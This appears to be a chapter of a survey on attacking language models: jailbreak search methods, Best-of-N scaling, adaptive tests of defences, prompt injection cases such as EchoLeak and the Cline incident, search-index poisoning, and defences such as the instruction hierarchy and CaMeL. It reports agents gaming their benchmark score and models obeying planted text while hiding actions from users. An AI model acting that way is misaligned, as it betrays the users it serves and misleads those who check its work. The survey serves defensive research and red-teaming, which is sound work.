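Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, combined a hand-written prompt template with random search over a 25-token suffix. At each step, the program changed a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix and kept the change if it made the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. The search ran for up to 10,000 steps. For difficult requests, the researchers started from a suffix that had worked on an easier request.

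They reported success on all 50 test requests for several models of the time, including Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4. The search was not responsible for all of this success, because the handwritten template alone achieved 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anthropic's API did not reveal token probabilities, so for Claude models the researchers relied on prefilling or on a prompt developed against GPT-4 Turbo. Restricting what an API reveals can therefore block a particular method. OpenAI had already changed a setting that two earlier search attacks depended on, and neither worked afterwards.

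Gradients add surprisingly little. With the same computing budget, Nurlanov and colleagues' basic random search succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2 and GCG succeeded on 45%, a difference within the margin of error. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based choices with random ones, the success rate rose from 25% to about 33%. They had more success using a language model to write fluent attack prompts.

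Nurlanov and colleagues got a larger improvement by addressing a flaw in the objective. A model may produce the target opening and then refuse, so the suffix with the lowest loss is not always the best jailbreak. They saved candidate suffixes throughout the search and tested which ones led to harmful answers on the source model. This and a stricter loss function raised success on Llama 2 to about 80%.

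Some searches need even less information. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that learns only whether each query was flagged. It defeated the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 660,000 queries and those protecting GPT-5 after 800,000, but it raised so many flags that an ordinary account would probably have been banned.

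### Best-of-N

Best-of-N jailbreaking sends a model random variations of a harmful request until one draws a harmful reply or N attempts have been made. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) scrambled the request's letters, changed its capitalisation at random and altered some characters, while keeping it readable. Another model judged each reply. If the reply was harmless, they altered the original request afresh instead of trying to improve the previous version.

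With up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, the method worked on 89% of them for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers checked the apparent successes by hand. Sending a request once, unaltered, worked only 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 attempts per request, the method worked on 50% of requests for GPT-4o and 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the whole GPT-4o test cost $9. The method also worked with images and speech, and researchers have since used it to extract books from models.

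Simple repetition explains part of this success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000 gives little protection against an attacker who can keep asking. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance is 9.5% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 5,000.

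With 500 attempts per request, altered prompts worked 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones, depending on the model.

### Why attempts are not independent

Attempts that share an altered prompt are not independent, because some alterations are much more effective than others. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked about 20% of the time. That is far more often than a fresh alteration usually works, but it also means most of these jailbreaks are unreliable.

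Some requests are also much harder than others, so a long run of failures on the same request suggests that it is hard and that the next attempt will probably fail too. If ten out of 100 requests have a 1% chance of success on each attempt and the other ninety never succeed, the average chance is 0.001, the same as before. After 1,000 attempts per request, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the ten easier requests and on none of the others, so the success rate is 10% rather than 63%.

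Real requests vary more gradually. Hughes and colleagues found that the average attack success rate (ASR) approximately followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The constant a sets the starting difficulty, and b sets how quickly extra attempts help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply that b is about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts then roughly halves −log(ASR), so the success rate would rise from 41% at 100 attempts to about 62% at 1,000 and 78% at 10,000. The independence formula with p at 0.001 gives a much steeper rise, from 9.5% at 100 attempts to almost 100% at 10,000.

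*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and explained the difference. For any single request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the independence formula predicts. The power law appeared only in the average across requests, because enough of them had a tiny chance of success on each attempt to slow the overall rise. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than a power law, because every request to it succeeded within the allowed number of attempts and none was hard enough to slow the average.

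A reliable curve would let a red team estimate the risk from a persistent attacker without sending every query. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the result after 10,000, and for text their average error was 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were too low for the most vulnerable models. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes forecasting from fewer attempts by first estimating how the chance of success varies between requests. Such an estimate applies only to the set of requests used to make it.

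Later work casts doubt on the idea that a single curve describes how attack success grows with the number of attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested a combined attack and found that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100. The standard forecasting model fitted this pattern badly. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) tested small open-weight models with up to 10,000 attempts and found that the power law's exponent changed as the number of attempts grew. In Biroli's model, failures become rare faster than a fixed power law predicts, so a forecast from a small test could understate the danger of a large attack. Requests that never succeed would instead make the forecast overstate the danger. A power law is a reasonable summary of the attempts researchers have made, but a weak basis for predicting the results of a hundred times as many.

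### Testing defences with adaptive attacks

Many developers test their defences on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks, or run a standard algorithm such as GCG without adjusting it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, examined how much such tests reveal by attacking 12 published defences. Most of these had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

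For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it. They drew on four kinds:

- gradient-based search;
- reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes prompts and training rewards it for the successful ones;
- a genetic algorithm, in which a language model rewrites the most promising prompts;
- an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

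The automated attacks used the results of each round to choose the next set of prompts. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power and checked successful attacks by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text or repeats the user's task | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt that discourages harmful answers | 96% to 98% |
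| Circuit Breakers; StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret phrase | Bypassed in every trial |
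| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's task and looks for the same actions | 76%; 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Meta-SecAlign had reported that attackers succeeded 2% of the time with a standard, fixed set of prompt injections. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks.

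Nasr and colleagues argue that a fixed test mostly measures whether a defence can handle attacks its designers already knew about. Some designers even use known attacks to train or tune the defence. The available collections of attacks are small, so a defence can fit them closely without stopping new ones, which a real attacker is free to try. On this view, fixed attacks alone do not really test a defence. Even passing a strong adaptive test does not prove that a defence is safe.

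The figures in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different tasks and attacks for each. Some attackers also had generous access, including a detector's confidence score after each attempt. A defence that fails under these conditions may still stop careless attackers. The researchers accept that detectors are useful for this, but not that making an attack more expensive is enough if a few days of computing can overcome the defence. FAR.AI's leaderboard compares models by what it costs to break them. This is a sensible measure when the attacker is a petty criminal, but it is much less reassuring when the attacker is a well-funded group.

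Human attackers outperformed automated search in the study. On a selected subset of cases, the search algorithm succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because it counts a case as a success if anyone in a large group solved it. It still suggests that a defence can pass an automated test and fail against people.

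### AI agents that devise search algorithms

Adapting an attack to each defence takes expert time, and AI agents can now do some of that work. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published search methods, the results of each, and a program that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. An agent proposed a new search algorithm, wrote the code, ran it, studied the result and tried again, typically for about 100 rounds. The new algorithms, like GCG, then produced the attack prompts.

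One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, developed its algorithms using a single harmful request. The researchers then tested them on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best algorithm made the classifier label 80% of these requests as safe, compared with 48% for the best existing method. A separate run produced a quite different algorithm that reached 75%. An attacker would still need to get past the refusals of the model the classifier protects.

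In a second experiment, the agents had to make three older open-weight models output random sequences of tokens. This task doesn't involve harmful content, so an algorithm's success depends only on how well it searches. The researchers then tried the best algorithms on a prompt injection task against the 70-billion-weight version of Meta-SecAlign, which the agents had never attacked. An attack succeeded if the model output one chosen word instead of following the user's instruction. The best new algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the strongest existing method succeeded on 82%, even after the researchers had tuned its settings with standard software.

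To test how much the agents depended on earlier work, the researchers removed every method from the library except GCG. Performance fell sharply, with Claude Opus 4.6's loss on the random-token task rising from 0.12 to 2.12 and GPT-5.5's from 1.06 to 6.03. These losses are scores on the development task, not attack success rates. The agents also kept their internet access, which Claude Opus 4.6 used to find one of the missing methods, so the experiment does not show what an agent could do with no outside help.

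The agents' algorithms were mostly new combinations of old ideas with better settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had stopped improving. The agents also looked for ways to cheat. After running out of real improvements, Claude made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random starting points. This lowered its development score but did not help on new targets. GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the target text into the starting prompt, and the researchers excluded that result.

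All of these algorithms need the target's weights, so an attacker could not use them directly on a closed model. They are more immediately useful to developers, who have the weights and can test defences before release. The researchers propose that any new defence should at least withstand attacks that agents design in this way. The human competitors' results in *The Attacker Moves Second* support treating this as a minimum.

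## Prompt injection through documents and tools

An assistant that reads email, web pages and files takes in text from strangers, some of whom write it to take control of the assistant. A jailbreak, by contrast, usually comes from the person using the model. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), Mascellino reported that another company, Zscaler, had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Criminals are evidently trying the technique, but these findings don't show how often it works.

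### Whose instructions the attack overrides

A prompt injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in a document or a tool's output. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes three parties to a typical application: the operator who builds it, the user, and outsiders whose text the model reads. A jailbreak attacks the model developer's policy on what to refuse. A direct injection attacks the operator, and an indirect one usually attacks the user. Nasr and colleagues define prompt injection more narrowly, as an attack that turns the system against the user's intent, which excludes direct injections.

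Suppose a customer gets the appliance shop's assistant to ignore its instructions and write a poem about gardening. This is a direct injection but not a jailbreak, because the developer never trained the model to refuse poems. If the customer instead gets it to explain how to make a weapon, that is a jailbreak, and it is also an injection if the shop's system prompt prohibited the subject.

Suppose a user asks a browsing agent for the price of a kettle, and a web page contains an instruction to sign the user up for a newsletter. This is an indirect injection, and the user is the victim. But not every instruction on a web page is an attack. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a link with an instruction to click for a basketball score. An agent looking for the score should follow it.

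A document planted in a search index is harder to classify. If it contains a command, it is an ordinary indirect injection, but it may contain only a false claim. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates attacks on an agent's control flow, which give it a different task, from attacks on its data flow, which feed it false content while it works on the right task. A false claim fits the definition of injection only loosely. An outsider's text prevents the correct answers the operator wanted, but the model may have followed all its instructions.

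### Instructions and data in one stream

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early competition in which contestants supplied a sentence for a template that told a model to translate the following sentence into Spanish. If the supplied sentence is itself an instruction, the model receives two instructions in a row, and nothing about the tokens makes the model treat the second only as text to translate. The model should translate the instruction, but in a similar test by Wallace and colleagues, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed it.

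The model chooses its next action a from a single probability distribution:

P(a | s, u, d)

Here s is the system prompt, u is the user's request and d is the document. An attacker who controls only d can still raise the probability of a chosen action, because every part of the input affects that probability. Applications put special tokens between the parts to mark where each came from, but these tokens help only as far as the model has been trained to treat the text after them differently. Wallace and colleagues compare this situation to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

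The planted text does not have to look hostile. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for complete worked answers. The page showed five questions, but the text that software extracts from the PDF included a sixth that a reader could not see. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the sixth question anyway.

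### How a planted sentence becomes an action

Suppose Maya has an assistant that can read and send her email. As a prank, a colleague sends her a lunch menu and adds a sentence in white type on a white background, asking any assistant handling the message to accept an invitation to Friday's karaoke.

1. Maya asks for a summary of today's email.
2. The model writes a command to fetch the messages. The software runs it and returns their text, including the white sentence.
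3. The software adds this text to the system prompt and Maya's request, and the model continues the sequence.
4. The planted sentence raises the probability of a command to send email. The model writes one that accepts the invitation.
5. The command has the right format and the assistant has permission to send email, so the software runs it.
6. The model writes a summary that mentions the menu and two meetings, but not the karaoke.

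The prank would fail if the model ignored the sentence at step 4 or the software asked Maya for confirmation at step 5. An honest summary at step 6 would at least let her cancel.

An attacker could use the same route to steal private messages. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral analyse a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an outsider extract data with one crafted email. The victim did not have to click anything, and the attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

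### Poisoned search indexes

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, to answer questions from a collection of documents that is too large to fit in a prompt. A typical system searches the collection by converting the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then puts the few passages closest to the question in the prompt. Anyone who can add to the collection, perhaps by editing a wiki or posting a review, may therefore be able to get text into the prompt.

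A planted passage has to rank highly in the search and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) treated writing such passages as an optimisation problem. Its attack succeeded 90% of the time with five planted texts for each target question in a database of millions. Five texts can be enough because the model sees only the few passages that the search retrieves. If a system retrieves five passages and the planted ones rank highest, the model sees no genuine source.

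Later attacks use simpler text. One version in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a passage that repeats the question, calls the correct answer outdated and presents a false answer as the latest finding. In the paper's harmless example, the system answers that we live in the 19th century. Because the passage targets one question, the system can still answer a related question correctly. The researchers therefore had a language model write the false claim as more coherent background knowledge.

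The defences that *PoisonedRAG* tested were insufficient. *RevPRAG* (2024) proposes looking for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, the internal values it computes while answering. Operators who rent a closed model normally can't access these values.

Despite its name, index poisoning belongs with prompt injection rather than training-data poisoning, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attack takes effect when the search finds the passage and stops when the operator deletes it. Poisoned training text changes the weights, so deleting the text after training does not repair the model. A single web page could be used for both attacks if a developer later collected it for training.

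### The 2025 indirect prompt injection challenge

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public contest in indirect injection with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI developers and the British and US government institutes that test AI. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers an earlier contest, held in spring 2025, that mixed direct and indirect attacks.

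The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, four of which they used in a first round and left out of the main results. In each of the 41, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the attacker could fill in part of one outside source.

| Type of agent | Scenarios | Where the attacker could plant text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | Messages, reviews and similar fields in tool outputs | 4.82% |
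| Computer use | 8 | Sidebars, adverts and other parts of a web page | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | Code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes | 2.51% |

In one scenario, a marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also checked whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. Dziemian and colleagues required attacks to stay hidden because users tend to read only that reply, and the full record of an agent's actions is often too long to inspect.

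Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 main scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. General ability did not explain the differences well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but the attack success rate was 4.8% against Kimi, compared with 8.5% against Gemini.

The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. So text that people refine against a strong model seems to transfer much better than the text that Hofer and colleagues optimised by machine on a small one. One participant wrote 63 near-identical attacks that presented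 the situation as a simulation with its own control panel. This template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. The organisers also switched off reasoning for most models, and the one model they tested both ways was slightly more resistant with reasoning on. But the rates include the failed drafts participants made before finding a working attack. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same models, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore reflects how hard it is to find an attack more than how often a finished one works. Attackers have also improved since the contest.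 Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report in *GPT-Red* (2026) that OpenAI's automated red-teamer found more working attacks on these scenarios than people did.

### The attack on Cline

Claude Opus 4.5 was also the model in one of the best-documented real cases. In December 2025, Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding tool, set up an agent to sort the bug reports and requests posted on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one, and the agent could run commands on its host machine.

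Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how an attacker could exploit this. Instructions in the title of a report could make the agent run the attacker's code. The agent had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with the process that published new versions each night. By planting files in the cache, an attacker could run code in that process and steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

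The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and made it public on 9 February after getting no useful response (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). Cline removed the agent within half an hour, but while replacing its credentials, it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used the exposed credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed up for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines without their consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no evidence that the attacker had accessed users' data.

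The intruder may have got in through the agent. Khan found signs of tampering with the cache and considers the agent the most obvious route, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" used it. The flaw itself is well established, because Claude ran the planted command every time Khan tested it on a copy of Cline's repository.

In the challenge, the same model had taken the harmful action in at most about 3% of attempts. One likely reason for the difference is that Cline's software pasted the stranger's title straight into the operator's instructions to the agent.

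### Training models to rank their sources

One defense, known as the instruction hierarchy, is to train the model to give some sources of instructions priority over others. In the version Wallace and colleagues proposed, the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks tool outputs. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible examples, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across levels and trained the model to satisfy every part. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

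This improved resistance to system prompt theft by 63% and to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks. The researchers expected that powerful attacks would still work.

OpenAI has since developed the method on newer models. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, add a level for the application developer, between the system and the user, and define the hierarchy formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the set of replies that satisfy source i, counting from the most trusted. Then

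Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

If the appliance shop requires English and a customer asks for fewer than 50 words, only short English replies satisfy both. None of these would follow an instruction in a product review to reply in French, so the model ignores that instruction.

During training, a second model repeatedly revised its attacks against the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and a program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the higher-ranked instruction. Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The quality of ordinary chat dropped slightly, with the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, falling from 71% to 66%.

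A defense with an 88.2% success rate still fails 11.8% of the time, which gives a persistent attacker many chances to succeed. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks also defeated StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, two other defenses that rely on training.

The formal rule also has a gap, because it discards only instructions that conflict with something more trusted. Accepting an invitation does not conflict with Maya's request, and Howard's sixth algebra question did not conflict with the first five. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool outputs. But a model that ignores them all cannot follow the steps in a manual when a user wants it to.

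The hierarchy also relies on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that if the surrounding software marks untrusted text as privileged, training makes the model give that text more weight. Some attackers forge the markers. At Cline, the software itself mislabeled the untrusted text, and training the model to rank sources better might not have helped.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

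The other response is to assume that some injections will work and design the system so they can do little damage. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Copilot had all three in the EchoLeak case. Removing any one blocks this kind of data theft, though an attacker might still delete files or corrupt an answer.

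A design called CaMeL keeps more of the assistant's abilities by dividing the work between two models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a planning model that decides what to do without receiving any tool output, and a quarantined model that reads the output but makes no decisions. In Maya's case, the planner would receive only her request and write a plan to fetch the messages, summarise them and show her the result. The plan would have no step for sending email, and the karaoke sentence could not add one because the planner would never receive it.

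CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox, which restricts a program to certain functions. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still leak data in a plausible message. A policy based on the data's origin could let Maya's assistant send a file to an address she typed, but not to one it found in an incoming message.

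The case for such designs rests more on how they work than on measured success rates. If the planner never reads the attacker's text, it doesn't matter how persuasive that text is. This should hold even for attacks not yet invented, provided the policy and software are correct. Dziemian and colleagues call for such defences because a single template worked on so many models.

These designs have weaknesses. The quarantined model can still treat a false document as accurate, so CaMeL's separation does not stop a poisoned index from causing a wrong answer. Some tasks also cannot be planned in advance. If Maya asks the assistant to do whatever her manager's latest email requires, the planner cannot write the steps without knowing what the email says. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that plans written in a restricted form of Python are hard to analyse automatically, which weakens any guarantee about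 where data can flow.

A designer can also overlook a route of attack. Cline had given its agent only limited permissions on GitHub, but the shared cache provided a way around them. The company has since stopped using caches in any process that handles publishing credentials, and says any future agent of this kind will have read-only access and be unable to run commands.

### Testing the deployed system

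A test on the bare model can show how often planted text changes the model's behaviour, but not which outsiders can get text into a particular product, how the software labels that text, or what the resulting command can reach. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, argue that defences designed for systems that only take input and produce output do not transfer cleanly to systems that act. Tests designed for input-output systems have the same limitation.

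A red team at the appliance shop could post a product review containing a harmless instruction, such as telling the assistant to add a gift note to the next order. It would then check whether the review reached the model, whether the model tried to add the note, whether the order system accepted the change and whether the customer was told. The results would show which part of the system needs fixing. For example, if the model tries to add the note but the order system rejects the change, the order system's control works but the model is still vulnerable to injected instructions.

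An attack is easier to undo if the user notices it. In the 2025 challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In about 53% of those cases, its reply also met the judges' conditions, such as hiding the attack. The published rate of 8.5% counts only attacks that met both criteria. For an action that nobody can reverse, such as a bank transfer, the 16% figure is more relevant.

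## Language models that attack other models

A red team can use another language model to write thousands of realistic test messages for the appliance shop's assistant. Unlike GCG's strings, these attacks are usually fluent, so a filter that flags improbable text is unlikely to catch them. The methods differ mainly in how they use the target's replies. The simplest use them only to sort successful attacks from failed ones. Others have the attacking model read each reply and revise its prompt, or train the attacking model with rewards for successful attacks.

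### From bulk test cases to tree search

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) set the basic pattern. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern, in which one model writes attacks, the target answers each one, and an evaluator decides which attacks succeeded. In the simplest version, the red team generates many attacks and keeps the successful ones.

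The shop's red team could ask a model for 5,000 customer messages that might get the assistant to reveal someone else's address, then read only the replies that the evaluator flags. This takes little effort and tests a wide range of messages, but the later messages don't build on the replies to earlier ones. The team will also miss any failure that the evaluator cannot recognise. Many evaluators are classifiers for offensive or criminal content, and Padmakumar and colleagues expect these to do poorly at spotting stolen data or malware.

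PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds feedback. The attacking model proposes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The attacker then uses the reply and score to refine its prompt. The paper's title refers to jailbreaks in twenty queries, whereas a standard GCG run measures the loss 256,000 times.

A single line of revisions can get stuck, so *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra et al., 2023) searches a tree of them instead. The attacker writes several revisions of each prompt, and an evaluator discards any that are off topic. The program sends the rest to the target, keeps the highest-scoring ones and repeats the process with them. For example, the shop's red team might start with one message and generate four revisions. If one no longer asks for an address, the program sends the other three, keeps the best two and generates four revisions of each. PAIR and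 tree search both need only black-box access.

### Reasoning models that hold a conversation

In PAIR, the target sees only the latest prompt. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, let the attacker hold a whole conversation with the target. They gave four reasoning models a system prompt with a harmful request to pursue and some persuasive techniques to try. Each conversation began with a greeting and ran for ten turns without human help. The researchers tested 70 requests, on subjects such as cybercrime and weapons, on nine target models. Three judge models rated the replies from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for guidance that a layperson could follow.

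The paper's headline success rate is 97%, which counts the 68 of 70 requests that drew a top-scoring reply in at least one of 36 pairings of attacker and target. This is a generous way to count. Success varied widely by attacker. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. It varied just as much by target. At least one attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests, against GPT-4o on 61% and against Claude 4 Sonnet on only 3%.

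As a control, the researchers sent each request directly to the targets. Even DeepSeek-V3, the most compliant, gave a top-scoring answer only 4% of the time. The conversations clearly made a difference, but some of the gain may have come from extra chances, since the attackers had ten turns and the direct requests had one. The experiment also didn't test attackers without reasoning, so it is weak evidence that reasoning caused the gain.

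Qwen3 235B did badly because it often revealed its strategy to the target or mistakenly began trying to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini usually stopped once they had a harmful answer, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue. Grok 3 Mini kept prompting the target for more detail. The attackers mostly used techniques from their instructions, such as flattery and claims of an educational purpose, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond that. A model probably needs to be trained to attack other models before it can invent new techniques.

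### Training an attacker with rewards

In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes a prompt x, the target gives a reply y, and a judge gives the pair a score S(x, y). Training adjusts the attacker's weights to raise its average score:

maximise E[S(x, y)], where x comes from the attacker and y from the target

An attacker trained this way may find one trick that works and keep repeating it. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that earlier methods tended to produce varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. They first generated a varied set of goals, then trained an attacker to achieve them.

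Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA also started from a list of goals. For each goal, a large model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a marking scheme. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with a low reward for badly formatted output, a slightly higher one for a failed attack and a high one for a success. The model also got better at attacks with goals it had not seen in training. The researchers confirmed this with separate detection software, so the model had not just learned to score well with the original judge.

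The reward can also be too rare to learn from. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 succeeds and the attacker generates 64 prompts per training step. Then 99.4% of steps contain no success. In those steps, every prompt gets the same score, so the attacker gets no signal about which one came closest.

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, dealt with this by making the target easy at first. They fine-tuned a copy of the target until it rarely refused, then calculated the difference between its weights and the original weights, W₀. By adding only a fraction α of this difference, ΔW, they could create targets of intermediate difficulty:

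W = W₀ + α × ΔW

Training starts with α at 1. Whenever the attacker's average score reaches a set threshold, the program lowers α by one step. The score drops, then recovers as the attacker improves. In the last stage, α is zero and the attacker attacks the original model.

The attacker, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, was used to elicit detailed instructions for making chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. The researchers compared their curriculum with direct training on the original target and with an existing method called the propensity bound, which samples harmful replies from a weakened target and rewards a prompt according to how likely it makes the original target to produce them.

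| Experiment | Target | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker per task, four tasks | Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 0% | 0% to 10% | Under 1% to 50% |
| One attacker per task, four tasks | Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 0% | 0% | Under 1% to 34% |
| One attacker per task, four tasks | GPT-OSS-120B | 0% to 16% | Near 0% | 26% to 61% |
| One attacker trained on eight tasks, tested on 39 others | Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 7% | 60% | 44% |
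| One attacker trained on eight tasks, tested on 39 others | GPT-OSS-120B | 56% | 63% | 54% |

These are success rates for a single prompt and a single reply, averaged over three training runs. Another language model, not a chemist, judged whether the instructions were credible. The curriculum helped most when the attacker had one hard task to learn. The researchers had chosen tasks on which an attacker without this training never succeeded in thousands of attempts. When the attacker learned eight tasks together, the easier ones may have prepared it for the harder ones, which would explain why direct training did so well against GPT-OSS.

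The curriculum requires the target's weights. Criminals could use it on open-weight models, but for a closed model only the developer can.

### GPT-Red's access to its targets

OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train attackers on a much larger scale. In December 2025, it retrained the agent in its Atlas browser after an automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection. According to CyberScoop, the attacker tried each injection in a simulator, then used a record of the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the attack.

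GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is the most powerful attacker in this line of work. Wallace and colleagues trained it from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. They call this the largest documented safety training run. GPT-Red's main purpose is to find indirect prompt injections, but it also attempts jailbreaks and direct injections.

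Under its threat model, GPT-Red may edit one tool result, such as an email or a search result, or a small number of unprivileged files, but not files that contain the user's standing instructions. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original text of whatever it will edit. It can also query the defender, the model under attack, a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes receives the defender's full record of reasoning and actions, often with token probabilities.

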